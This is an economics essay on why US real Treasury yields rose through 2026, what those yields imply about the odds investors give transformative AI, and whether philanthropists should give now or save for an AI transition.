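The studies of model releases mostly use data that end in 2025, when the ten-year US real yield was about 2%. By December 2026 it was almost 3%. Chow and colleagues would expect yields to rise if investors had started to take transformative AI seriously. But governments were also borrowing heavily, the US was at war with Iran, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates.

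### How far yields have risen

On 17 September 2026 the US Treasury sold $19 billion of ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.653%, the highest since 2008, as 杨 reported in *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*. Demand was weak, with investors bidding for 2.24 times the amount on offer, compared with an average of 2.43 times at the previous three auctions. A week later the thirty-year Treasury yield, which is not adjusted for inflation, reached 5.44%, its highest since 2004 (Phillips, 2026, *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*).

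Real yields then rose further. The ten-year TIPS yield was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The highest monthly average from 2003 to 2024 was 2.89%, in November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*).

The ten-year real yield averaged 1.29% in January 2023, when *AGI and the EMH* came out, and 1.41% in February. It has risen by about 1.6 percentage points since then, though not steadily. It reached 2.41% in October 2023 and later fell back. In March 2026 the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.896% (Enna, 2026, *Chaos of war bolsters 10-year real yield heading into this week’s auction*), but by July it had to pay 2.438% (Enna, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*). About two-thirds of the rise since early 2023 came after the March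 auction.

Thirty-year real yields have risen almost as much, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.973% at an auction in August 2026. That was the highest for this maturity since October 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

### Inflation, war and the Federal Reserve

Inflation is probably not the main reason real yields rose, even though US consumer prices increased 4.1% in the year to October 2026. TIPS compensate their holders for inflation, so an expected rise in prices should mainly affect the yields on ordinary bonds. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports that the ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.96 percentage points over the year to early December, while the real yield rose by 1.06 points. The gap between them, roughly the inflation investors expect over the next decade, narrowed slightly to about 2.2%. Chinn's *Is It Real?*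 (September 2026) also found that the rise in ten-year yields since late February was mostly in real rates.

Inflation can still raise real yields by leading the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. In September the Fed raised rates for the first time since 2023, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高，政府及企业借贷规模快速扩张引关注* (2026), a market report written by AI. In early December traders thought another increase that month was very likely, and the two-year Treasury yield was 1.34 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

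But two years are only a fifth of a ten-year bond's life, so an extra 1.34 points in each adds only about 0.27 points to the ten-year yield. The remaining rise of roughly 0.7 points must come from the following eight years. An ordinary campaign against inflation would not last that long. Either investors expect short-term rates to stay high well into the 2030s, or they want a larger term premium for holding long bonds.

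The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models meant to separate these two possibilities. In all three, expected short-term rates accounted for much of the 2026 rise, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), but their estimates of the term premium differed. Such estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe expected short-term rates or the term premium.

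The war with Iran probably caused some of the rise. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* points to large jumps in TIPS yields after the war began, and after President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025. In March, Enna wrote that the war and the tariffs could push yields up because oil had become more expensive, the government was borrowing billions for the attacks, and it would soon have to refund billions in tariffs to companies. These are good reasons for yields to jump in March, but they don't explain a thirty-year real yield of almost 3% in August as well. For the war to explain that, investors would have to expect its costs to last for decades, or be more worried about government debt because of it.

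### Government deficits

Robin Brooks, an economist, thinks debt is the main cause. The US budget deficit is likely to be about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6% of GDP, according to the Reuters analysis *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). The government has to borrow that much more every year, and investors may want a higher yield to lend it.

Brooks (2026) tests this in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* with data on which parts of the US economy save and which borrow. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, companies outside finance invested so much that they went from net savers to net borrowers. For a few years their borrowing matched the US current account deficit, which is roughly what the country borrows from abroad. In the first quarter of 2026, companies outside finance were still net savers, and the government was the large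 borrower.

This is good evidence that the government uses more of the country's savings than AI companies do. It is weaker evidence about why yields rose in 2026, because the data end in March, before most of the rise. Companies can also push up interest rates without becoming net borrowers. If they used to save $300 billion a year and now save $100 billion because they are building data centres, everyone else has $200 billion less to borrow.

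A large deficit also explains why yields are high more easily than why they have risen. Deficits can account for the past year's rise only if the government's expected borrowing grew or investors became less willing to finance it. Christensen and Rudebusch found that budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate up to September 2025, so deficits had some effect before the war.

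In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its purchases of its own long-term bonds and rely more on short-term borrowing. This gave a more direct test of whether the supply of government debt matters. Enna reports that thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points and recovered a little the next morning. Investors seem to accept lower yields when they expect to hold fewer long bonds, but the effect was small and did not stop the rise.

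Yields have risen in other countries too. In August, British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade. One fund manager told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI did. A strategist at Barclays added that central banks had stopped the bond purchases that used to hold yields down. Both points support explanations other than AI, although American borrowing can also raise European yields, since investors can choose between American and European bonds.

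### Borrowing for data centres

AI companies have been borrowing more. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Investors and analysts told Reuters that this borrowing was a leading reason for the rise in yields.

Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* reports that US companies with good credit ratings sold about $1.36 trillion of bonds from January to July, roughly $290 billion (27%) more than in the same months of 2025. Over the previous twelve months, private foreign investors had bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. Treasury yields had risen, but the gap between corporate and Treasury yields had not widened much. Some analysts took this as a sign that corporate bonds were drawing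 buyers away from government debt.

That last observation fits other explanations equally well, since larger deficits or faster growth would also raise Treasury and corporate yields together. If a surge in corporate bond issuance were the main cause, companies would probably have to offer higher yields relative to Treasuries to attract enough buyers. The $290 billion is also hard to compare with the deficit, because companies use some of the money from new bonds to repay old ones.

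Horwich's article for the Minneapolis Fed suggests a smaller effect. Capital spending by the five largest investors in data centres is on course to rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion in 2027, which would be close to a fifth of total US private investment, now about $5.5 trillion. Yet private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other buildings have fallen. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, told Horwich that one would expect a great investment opportunity to raise total investment, but that it had not risen.

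Data centres may still have raised interest rates even though total investment is flat. If the supply of savings is nearly fixed and technology companies are willing to pay 6% for a loan, rates will rise until homebuilders cancel enough projects to keep total investment about the same. Some of the fall in housing investment could therefore be a result of AI borrowing rather than an independent event that offsets it. Horwich mentions this possibility, but we cannot tell from the totals alone how much of the fall is due to AI borrowing and how much to interest rates that were already high.

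Cristina Arellano, another economist at the bank, gave a different reason to expect a modest effect. The technology sector produces about 15% of US output but makes up only 7% of consumption. The interest rate in the Ramsey formula depends on how fast consumption grows, so a boom in building data centres should raise the natural rate less than a boom in things households buy.

### Faster growth

In *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, the economics writer Matthew Klein (2026) offers a more cheerful explanation, which is that traders are becoming confident that the long stagnation after the 2008 financial crisis is over. US incomes and spending were growing by about 7% a year before subtracting inflation, and he saw no sign of a slowdown. A 5% bond yield does not look generous in such an economy. In his account, pandemic aid restored the finances of households and businesses, and governments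 then began spending on weapons, energy and factories. All of this started before the data-centre boom, which has since added to it.

Yields respond to news of growth. On 23 September the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.15 percentage points, its largest daily rise since April 2025, after business surveys suggested that the economy was booming. Economists at JPMorgan thought the surveys were consistent with GDP growing at 5% a year. But Phillips notes that the same surveys showed that the prices businesses pay were rising fast, so investors also had reason to expect the Fed to raise rates.

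Expected growth would have to increase a lot to explain the whole rise in real yields. In Chow and colleagues' data, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about half a point to the ten-year real rate. To explain the past year's 1.06-point rise, investors would have to expect growth to be about two points higher every year for a decade. With γ = 1, they would have to expect one point more, still a big revision for a country that usually grows by about 2% a year. Klein himself writes that a productivity boom like that of 1997 to 2004 is not yet visible in the data, and that rates would probably have to rise further if one came.

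### Two AI scares in autumn 2026

If AI is holding yields up, yields should fall when investors lose confidence in AI. Investors lost confidence twice in autumn 2026, and yields responded differently each time.

Investors first worried that data centres might never earn back their costs. In mid-October the bonds of the computing company CoreWeave fell below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that AI data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, but projected that they would get $3.6 trillion. On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points and the thirty-year yield by 10, to 5.43%, despite two high inflation reports. Yardeni concluded that investors expected slower economic growth because the AI boom might fade.

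The fall is consistent with the view that AI had been pushing yields up, but investors often buy government bonds when they are frightened, and yields might have fallen as much after a scare about banks. Even if AI was the reason, a single day's prices cannot show whether investors expected less borrowing, slower growth or both. They could have expected any of these without having a view on transformative AI.

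Brooks thought the sell-off of early November was a better test, and called it a "natural experiment". Voters had just backed limits on data centres, and AI shares were crashing. He reasoned that if data centres had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should now fall. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the "10y10y forward", the forward rate for the eleventh to twentieth years from now, did not. Brooks concluded that worries about government debt, not AI, explained the rise in long-term yields.

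However, limits on data centres should mostly affect the next few years. Companies that cannot build in 2027 or 2028 will borrow less in those years, which should lower two-year and ten-year yields and have little effect on rates in the 2040s. Brooks found this pattern.

A delay to transformative AI would have a similar effect. Suppose investors think an upheaval is equally likely in any year, and that this adds 1.15 percentage points to the real yield at every maturity. If they then rule it out for the next two years but leave the later risk unchanged, the ten-year yield falls by 0.23 points, a fifth of the 1.15, and the rate for years 11 to 20 does not change. Brooks's test is therefore good evidence against AI as the cause only if investors thought the setback was permanent.

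On 6 November the government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, when forecasters had expected 70,000, and the two-year yield rose 5 basis points that day. The election that week could also have changed what investors expected from taxes and spending.

The following week is harder to explain by optimism about AI. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% on 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), although AI shares had not recovered by then. The rise was about three times as large as the fall in ordinary yields during the October scare, so something other than optimism about AI can move real yields a good deal.

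Government borrowing and expectations about the Fed probably caused much of the rise in real yields in 2026. AI probably added to it through company borrowing and a stronger economy. The rise can be explained without assuming that investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

### The chance of an upheaval implied by yields

How much room do these yields leave for an extreme outcome, whether extinction or abundance? In the formula from 2023, the chance of one within T years is

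p = 1 − e^(−(y − r₀)T)

Here y is the actual real yield and r₀ is the ordinary rate, the yield investors would want if they saw no chance of an extreme outcome. At the September auction yield of 2.65%, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.115), or about 11%, if the ordinary ten-year rate is 1.5%, but only about 1.5% if the ordinary rate is 2.5%.

Past yields do not settle which is right. YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* gives a long-term average of 0.99% for the ten-year real yield, but FRED's monthly figures range from −1.07% in August 2021 to 2.89% in November 2008. The table shows the chance of an extreme outcome within ten years for several ordinary rates.

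| Ordinary ten-year real rate | Chance at a yield of 2.65% (September auction) | Chance at a yield of 2.95% (3 December) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (average for 2010 to 2019) | 20% | 23% |
| 1.0% (long-term average) | 15% | 18% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 13% |
| 2.1% (average for 2003 to 2007) | 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 1.5% | 4% |

The formula multiplies any error in the ordinary rate by ten years, so an error of one percentage point changes the answer by up to ten percentage points, which is most of the answer.

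The ordinary rate also changes over time. It cannot have been 1.5% in January 2023, when the actual yield was 1.29%, because the formula would then give a negative probability. If it is 2.5% now, it has risen by at least 1.2 percentage points in less than four years. Brooks's explanation would account for such a rise, since a government that borrows more has to pay higher interest whatever people expect from AI. The end of central banks' bond purchases would also account for it.

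The dispute over the cause of the rise is therefore largely about r₀, the ordinary rate, even when the explanation involves AI. If Meta borrows $30 billion for data centres, that raises r₀, whether or not its lenders expect AI to have made them rich or killed them by 2036. An AI boom that adds half a percentage point to economic growth also raises r₀. AI could therefore have caused the entire rise in yields since 2023 without investors seeing any chance of an extreme outcome.

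### Yields and AI forecasts

Some forecasters expect much more from AI, and soon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

If that development were certain to make money worthless by the end of 2036, a 35% chance of it would add 4.3 percentage points to the ten-year real yield, and a 65% chance would add 10.5 points. With an ordinary rate of 1.5%, the yield should then be between 5.8% and 12%. The actual yield of 2.95% is far below that range, and no reasonable ordinary rate would lower the range enough to include it. For the actual yield to be consistent with a 50% chance, the ordinary rate would have to be about −4%, nearly three points below the lowest monthly average from 2003 to 2024.

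But bondholders care about what their money will be worth, and the forecast covers only what AI will be able to do. Suppose investors accept a 50% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028. If the ordinary rate is 1.5%, the December yield is consistent with their view as long as they think that such AI, if it arrives by then, has only about a one in four chance of making their money worthless by 2036. If the ordinary rate is 2.5%, they must put that chance at about one in eleven. Someone who expects superhuman AI to spread slowly through the economy, and governments to keep it under control, could accept either estimate.

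Investors may also expect to become richer but still value money. If they expect to be ten times as rich and γ is 0.5, a dollar keeps almost a third of its value to them. A 20% chance of such wealth then has the same effect on the yield as a 14% chance that money will be worthless. Fear of losing their wages to AI could offset the effect of an even higher probability.

Two-year bonds are another useful comparison, because an error in the ordinary rate matters less over two years than over ten. The two-year Treasury yield was 4.86% in early December. Even if investors expected inflation of only 2% a year and would otherwise have lent at a real rate of zero, that yield is consistent with at most about a 6% chance that money will be worthless within two years. This limit is rough because the Fed strongly influences two-year yields, but it suggests that bond investors who accept the AI Futures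 Project's dates expect money to keep its value for some time after AI has overtaken the experts.

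## 2023 to 2026: whether high expected returns favour saving or spending

By December 2026 a donor could lend to the US government for ten years at almost 3% a year after inflation. A patient donor gains by waiting if the rate is that high because other lenders are impatient. But if it is high because of a danger that also threatens the donor's plans, the interest only compensates for that danger.

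### Lending to impatient people

Philip Trammell originally made the case for waiting in a forum post, *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). Suppose investments earn 7% a year, and investors require 2 points of that simply because they dislike waiting (this is their rate of pure time preference, or RPTP). The cost of making investors better off must then rise by the other 5% a year, mainly because they are getting richer. A donor who cares equally about welfare whenever it occurs can therefore do about 2% more good by investing the money for a year before giving it. After 35 years, the gift does about twice as much good.

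The argument fails if investors are not really impatient. Trammell considered this its most likely weakness, since some economists think people discount the future mostly because it is uncertain. If they are right, the 2 percentage points compensate for risk, and a donor who bears the same risk gains nothing. Trammell thought the evidence favoured genuine impatience.

The cost of helping the poorest people might also rise by more than 7% a year. One commenter quoted an account of a talk by Elie Hassenfeld, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Hassenfeld thought childhood vaccination had been the most cost-effective charity in the 1960s, but 80% of children now get their vaccines and charities cannot easily reach the rest. Trammell accepted that such a rise could make waiting a mistake for a while. But a donor can always give money to ordinary investors instead, and the cost of helping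 them rises by only 5% a year. A fund that earns 7% must therefore eventually do more good than it could today.

This seems to imply that nobody should ever give anything away. Trammell answers that the chance to invest on such good terms will end one day. If it ends because the world ends, the best plan is to keep investing and give everything away on the last day. Someone worried about AI cannot follow that plan, because nobody knows which day will be the last.

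Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed Trammell about the idea on a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and he gave the example of land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century pays, net, only about 10% of the price to own it after the lease ends. These prices imply that buyers discount future rents by about 2.3 percentage points a year more than they expect rents to grow.

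Trammell also considered a world in which poverty disappears. He calculated that after 279 years a fund growing at 4.4% a year would be 165,000 times as large, while a typical investor in a rich country would be 250 times as rich. If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, giving the whole fund to those investors would do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today.

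*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) uses different numbers and gets the opposite result. If $10 billion earns 7% a year for a century, it grows to $8.68 trillion. But if today's poorest countries are by then as rich as the US is now, the cost of saving a life there might rise from $5,500 to $7.5 million. The larger fund would then save about 1.16 million lives, whereas spending the $10 billion today would save 1.82 million. In this example, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, only slightly faster than the fund grows, so a slightly higher return or slightly slower growth in poor countries would reverse the result.

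Bouchard also argued that poor people would rather have the money now, since they could invest it themselves if they wanted to. Trammell replied that people are impatient on their own behalf and care too little about their descendants, so a donor who wants to help both should be more patient than they are. He added that his argument implies only that giving at some later date is probably better than giving today, not that waiting exactly a hundred years is.

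Trammell made an exception for AI, telling Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is likely within about a decade, donors have a brief and important opportunity they should not miss. AI might kill everyone, or make the world so rich that it has little use for charity, and savings would be wasted either way. If transformative AI is further off, he thought the answer becomes unclear again, because a better opportunity might come along before AI arrives.

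### The break-even return

A donor's break-even return, above which waiting does more good than spending now, has three parts:

b = (1 + δ) / ((1 − q)(1 − d)) − 1, or roughly δ + q + d

Here δ is the donor's own time preference, q is the yearly chance that the money will be lost or become useless, and d is the yearly fall in the good a surviving dollar does. A donor with no time preference who puts q at 2% and d at 3% breaks even at a 5.2% return. If better opportunities are coming, d is negative and the break-even return is lower.

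In the Ramsey formula, the market's real rate is ρ + m + γg − ½γ²σ². It includes investors' impatience (ρ), their chance of dying (m), and how much richer they expect to be (g). The table pairs each part with the donor's equivalent.

| Part of the market rate | Donor's equivalent | The donor gains by lending if |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | δ | the donor is more patient than investors |
| m | q | investors see more danger than the donor does |
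| γg − ½γ²σ² | d | investors expect their own need for money to fall faster than the need of the people the donor helps |

Trammell's argument concerns the top row. Transformative AI mostly affects the other two.

A charitable fund also faces dangers that bondholders do not, and q should include them all. Its trustees may lose interest in the founder's aims, or a government may take the money. Trammell mentioned the waqfs, charitable trusts under Islamic law, which, as he recalled, came to own well over a tenth of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. They lasted a long time but eventually lost most of their wealth to expropriation and the First World War.

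### When rates are high because investors are afraid

Suppose real rates are 3% and investors come to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone each year. The rate would then be 14.4%, because a lender who expects repayment in only nine cases out of ten must earn enough in those nine to make up for the tenth. Adding the two percentages gives a rough estimate of 13%.

A donor who agrees with the investors about the risk gains nothing from the higher rate. Each dollar grows to $1.144, but with a 10% chance that nobody will be left to spend it, its expected value is $1.03, the same as before. A donor who puts that chance at 2% a year expects $1.12 and should lend, while one who puts it at 20% expects $0.92 and should spend.

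The danger may also change what a dollar can achieve. Wiblin imagined unstoppable rays from space that had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity every year. They would raise the break-even return by only one percentage point. Trammell suggested that extinction risk seems more urgent than this because people assume they can reduce it. For a doner who funds AI safety, the case for spending now therefore depends mainly on whether early work makes disaster less likely.

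Societies may be least willing to pay to reduce extinction risk when they most need to. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk makes people impatient, and that having children cannot offset this because the risk threatens the children too. This impatience makes all long-term investments less attractive, including those that would reduce the risk. The paper suggests binding international agreements, for example on AI safety and biological weapons, to counteract this effect.

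If the yearly risk is 1% and never changes, humanity can expect to survive for about a hundred years, and cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about 0.1 years to that. At a constant 10%, humanity can expect only about ten years, and the same cut adds about 0.01 years. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to last a decade or two and then pass. On that view, surviving the transition secures a much longer future, and a high risk now makes prevention more valuable.

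### When rates are high because investors expect to be rich

Now suppose everyone is certain that the economy will grow by 30% a year, and the real rate is 31%. In five years, $1 million grows to $3.86 million. If the donor wants to help people whose incomes also grow by 30% a year, those people will be 3.71 times as rich by then. With γ = 1, each dollar will do 27% as much good as it does now, so the $3.86 million will do only 4% more good than $1 million would do now.

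If the boom does not reach the people the donor wants to help, and their incomes grow by only 2% a year, each dollar will still do 91% as much good as it does today. Waiting then does about three and a half times as much good as giving now. High rates caused by expected wealth therefore favour waiting when the donor's beneficiaries will not share in that wealth.

However, other donors may get rich too. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Alexander Berger said that if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares, new donors giving away 10% of their wealth each year would give about $40 billion annually, as much as four or five Gates Foundations. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites a range of $37 billion to $100 billion from Nan Ransohoff, whose model Berger also used.

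Berger pointed out that $40 billion is less than 10% of all US philanthropy, so it would barely affect what a dollar can do for most causes. The effect would be larger in small fields that people made rich by AI care about. If funding for AI safety grows tenfold over five years, and each doubling adds the same amount of good, an extra dollar will do a tenth as much good as before. A donor who waited those five years would need a return of 58% a year to break even, before counting any chance of losing the money.

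### Five years at different returns

A donor might be able to earn 15% a year for five years but think there is a 10% chance each year that the money will be lost or become useless. The money has a 59% chance of surviving, in which case it doubles, so each dollar saved becomes an expected $1.19. Saving is therefore better than spending now if a surviving dollar does at least 84% as much good later as a dollar does today. The table gives this threshold for other returns.

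| Yearly real return | Value of $1 after five years | Expected value after the chance of loss | Good a later dollar must do, compared with one today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.00 | $0.59 | 169% |
| 3% | $1.16 | $0.68 | 146% |
| 10% | $1.61 | $0.95 | 105% |
| 15% | $2.01 | $1.19 | 84% |
| 20% | $2.49 | $1.47 | 68% |
| 58% (tenfold growth) | $10.00 | $5.90 | 17% |

The chance of loss matters as much as the return. At 15% a year, the threshold falls to 64% if the yearly chance of loss is 5% and rises to 152% if it is 20%.

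These figures assume that the return and the chance of loss are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI shares. Suppose there is an even chance of an AI boom. In a boom, the shares grow to 3.5 times their value, but money has a 60% chance of becoming useless. Without a boom, the shares halve, and money has a 20% chance of becoming useless. The expected usable value is then 0.9 times the original investment. Multiplying the average growth (a factor of 2) by the average chance that money stays useful (60%) gives 1.2, which is too high because the gains come in the boom, when the donor is less likely to be able to use them.

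### How much to spend each year

The thresholds suit a small donor, whose gifts hardly affect how much good the next dollar can do. That donor's best plan is usually to give either everything or nothing now. A large donor runs out of good grants in any one year, so it has to spread its spending over time.

For a large donor, a higher return has two opposite effects. It makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the donor richer, so they can afford to give more now and still have plenty left. Suppose the donor has no time preference, faces a 10% yearly chance of loss and has equally good opportunities every year. The best share of the remaining fund to give away each year is

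1 − (0.9 · R^(1−γ))^(1/γ)

R is one plus the yearly return, and γ now measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as the year's budget grows.

| How fast returns diminish | Share to give each year at a 3% return | Share to give each year at a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 0.5) | 17% | 7% |
| Each doubling adds the same good (γ = 1) | 10% | 10% |
| Quickly (γ = 2) | 6.5% | 11.5% |

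If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, the investment return doesn't affect how much the donor should spend. The donor should give away 10% of the fund each year because there is a 10% chance of losing it. A higher return favours saving only if extra money keeps most of its value as budgets grow.

In other models too, the best spending rate is higher when AI is closer. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model in which, if AGI is about ten years away, it is best to spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still has not arrived. If AGI is about a century away, it is best to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. The model assumes that more money immediately produces more research, which the essay calls unrealistic.

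Michael Dickens, who had earlier modelled AI shares as a hedge, has to decide whether to save or spend his own money. He earned a lot at a technology start-up and put much of it into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later gifts to charity. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that his money will stop mattering after the "singularity" and aims to give an equal amount every year until then, but he does not know how many years to plan for. If a donor plans ten equal annual gifts and their investments only keep pace with the rising cost of doing good, 60% of the money will be unspent if the singularity comes after four years, and none will be left for the second decade if it takes twenty.

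### When the donor expects AI sooner than the market does

Bond yields are far below what investors would require if they saw a 10% chance each year of losing everything to AI. A donor who sees that chance needs a return of about 11% a year to break even by saving, even with no time preference and no decline in how much good a dollar can do. At 3% a year, $1 million grows to $1.34 million in ten years, but has only a 35% chance of still being useful. Its expected value is about $470,000, so the donor should spend it now.

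The same reasoning can justify borrowing, which Chow and colleagues call "impatient philanthropy" and suggest as a way to fund AI safety. They ask donors who expect AI sooner than the market does to stop using the market rate as their own discount rate, but otherwise to compare costs and benefits as before.

A donor who borrows $1 million for ten years at a real rate of 5% would owe $1.63 million. If the donor is right that there is a 35% chance money will still matter by then, the expected cost of repayment is about $570,000, which is less than the amount borrowed.

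Charities would find it hard to take up this bargain. A lender who does not share the charity's fears will care about the 35% case, in which the charity has to repay, and will ask where the money would come from. A charity that raises $500,000 a year and borrows $1 million at 6% would owe $1.79 million after ten years, more than three and a half years' income. If AI turned out slower than expected, the charity would have to cut its work while that work was still needed. It would also need good projects to spend the loan on today.

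Endowed foundations can avoid these problems by spending their endowments faster, which has much the same effect as borrowing. A loan is more useful to someone whose wealth is tied up, such as an employee of an AI company who has promised to donate shares but cannot sell them yet. But if AI shares crashed, that employee would still owe the same amount and have less to repay it with.

A donor who thinks investors underestimate AI also has a reason to wait, because shares in AI companies may be underpriced. Even a donor who would never hold bonds might gain by holding those shares for a few years. If the shares triple in three years and money remains useful for another two, waiting does more good unless a dollar spent then does less than a third as much good as a dollar spent now. If the shares rise only as the transition ends, the donor should have spent the money at the start. The donor therefore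 has to predict both when the transition will happen and whether the shares will rise early enough for the money to be useful.

### Saving for influence after automation

People influence the world through their work as well as their money. They can do research, run for office, go on strike or work for a charity they believe in. If AI does all the work, most of the influence people have left might come from their wealth. Maresca's 2025 model captures part of this by making a household's share of AI labour depend on how much capital it owns when AI arrives.

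In 2020, Trammell similarly told Wiblin and colleagues that AI could make savings more valuable by finding new ways to do good with them. It might also make savings less likely to be lost, by protecting property more reliably and helping institutions keep to their founders' aims for a very long time.

Maresca and a co-author used the 2025 model to suggest that individuals may want to save more before most people start to expect transformative AI soon, unless they think AI will probably kill everyone or make everyone rich almost immediately. They also advise charities that work on AI safety to hold assets that gain value when interest rates rise. They think these charities would do the most good with extra money when the public comes to expect transformative AI soon, which would also push rates up.

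Saving for influence works only for people who save more than others, and in the model nobody does. The model leaves out the risk of extinction. A donor who sees a 10% yearly chance of extinction has to weigh it against any extra influence, and must trust that whoever controls advanced AI will respect property rights. Extra saving may also help pay for data centres, which could bring AI sooner.

The choice of asset can matter more than the decision to save. In Maresca's 2026 model, the economy grows by 11% a year, safe bonds pay almost nothing and shares return over 20%. After five years, the economy would be 69% larger. A donor who held bonds would have about the same amount of money as before, or 41% less relative to the economy. A donor who held shares returning 20% would have two and a half times as much, or 48% more relative to the economy. With a 10% yearly chance of loss, the donor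 with shares should wait if a later dollar does at least 68% as much good as one today, while the donor with bonds should wait only if it does at least 169% as much.

The high return on shares compensates for risk, though. A premium of that size implies a volatility of roughly 32%. At that volatility, a 20% average return compounds at about 15%, and the typical shareholder would only double their money in five years.

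The 2025 model favours a different asset. In that model, loans pay 10–16% a year, while capital earns only a few per cent but brings a share of AI labour. Lending therefore suits a donor who wants to spend before AI arrives, and owning capital suits one who wants influence afterwards. A plan to "save for the intelligence explosion" needs to specify which assets to hold, though someone unsure which model is right could hold both loans and capital.

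### MacAskill's case for waiting

In 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued for saving. He thinks large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI improves very quickly because it does the research itself, instead of treating AGI as a deadline. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode about early-stage research, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss why donors should expect AI investments to grow by 10 to 100 times.

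His main reason is that charities find it hard to hire good people quickly, and AI that can replace human workers would remove that limit. A donor could then pay for AI systems to work on defences against engineered diseases, on computer security, or on neglected questions in philosophy. Forethought also describes a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions do.

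Growth of 10 to 100 times over five years means a return of 58% to 151% a year. Even with a 50% chance of losing everything, waiting would win if a later dollar did more than 20% as much good as one today, assuming growth of 10 times, or more than 2%, assuming growth of 100 times. A return that high makes a strong case for waiting, but MacAskill gets it by assuming that the market underrates AI. One reader replied that if unusually high returns were that easy to get, everyone in a position to earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

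In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30–50% instead. For a donor with $1 billion, that would mean giving $300–500 million rather than $50 million.

Its main argument is that future donors already own AI shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding in their field. If they wait for their money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also grow tenfold. The donor will then provide $10 billion out of about $1 trillion, or 1%. If the good a donor does is proportional to their share of the funding, they will do about one-fiftieth as much good by waiting.

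The size of the return doesn't affect this argument, because it multiplies everyone's money equally. Nor does cheap AI labour, since everyone's money would buy more of it. But the $100 billion is at the top of Ransohoff's range and would have to go to a single field. If only $2 billion a year of new money went to the field, the donor's share would fall from 50% to 25%, which would be a much weaker reason to give now.

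The argument also depends on the other donors' shares doing well. If AI shares crashed, those donors would give much less than expected, and a donor who had saved in something else would be unusually valuable. *When to diversify?* recommends holding different assets from other donors for this reason, but MacAskill's plan relies on the same boom that would make the other donors rich.

The two sides agree more about grants that prepare for later giving. According to Manifund, MacAskill said that the best use of money now may often be to help donors give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. If $1 million is invested at 15%, it grows to about $2 million in five years. A $1 million grant today would do as much good if it made $10 million of later spending 20% more effective. Manifund thinks ordinary grants often improve later giving anyway, because new organisations need years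 to find out what works and to earn trust, and donors need practice. MacAskill likewise told Davidson that his whole argument might fail if learning to give well takes real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up.

Manifund also objects to putting off the decisions until AI can run a foundation by itself. People may have lost much of their influence by then, and to Manifund, giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment seems like letting it take over. Manifund would rather spend while people still hold power, for example on the 2028 US election.

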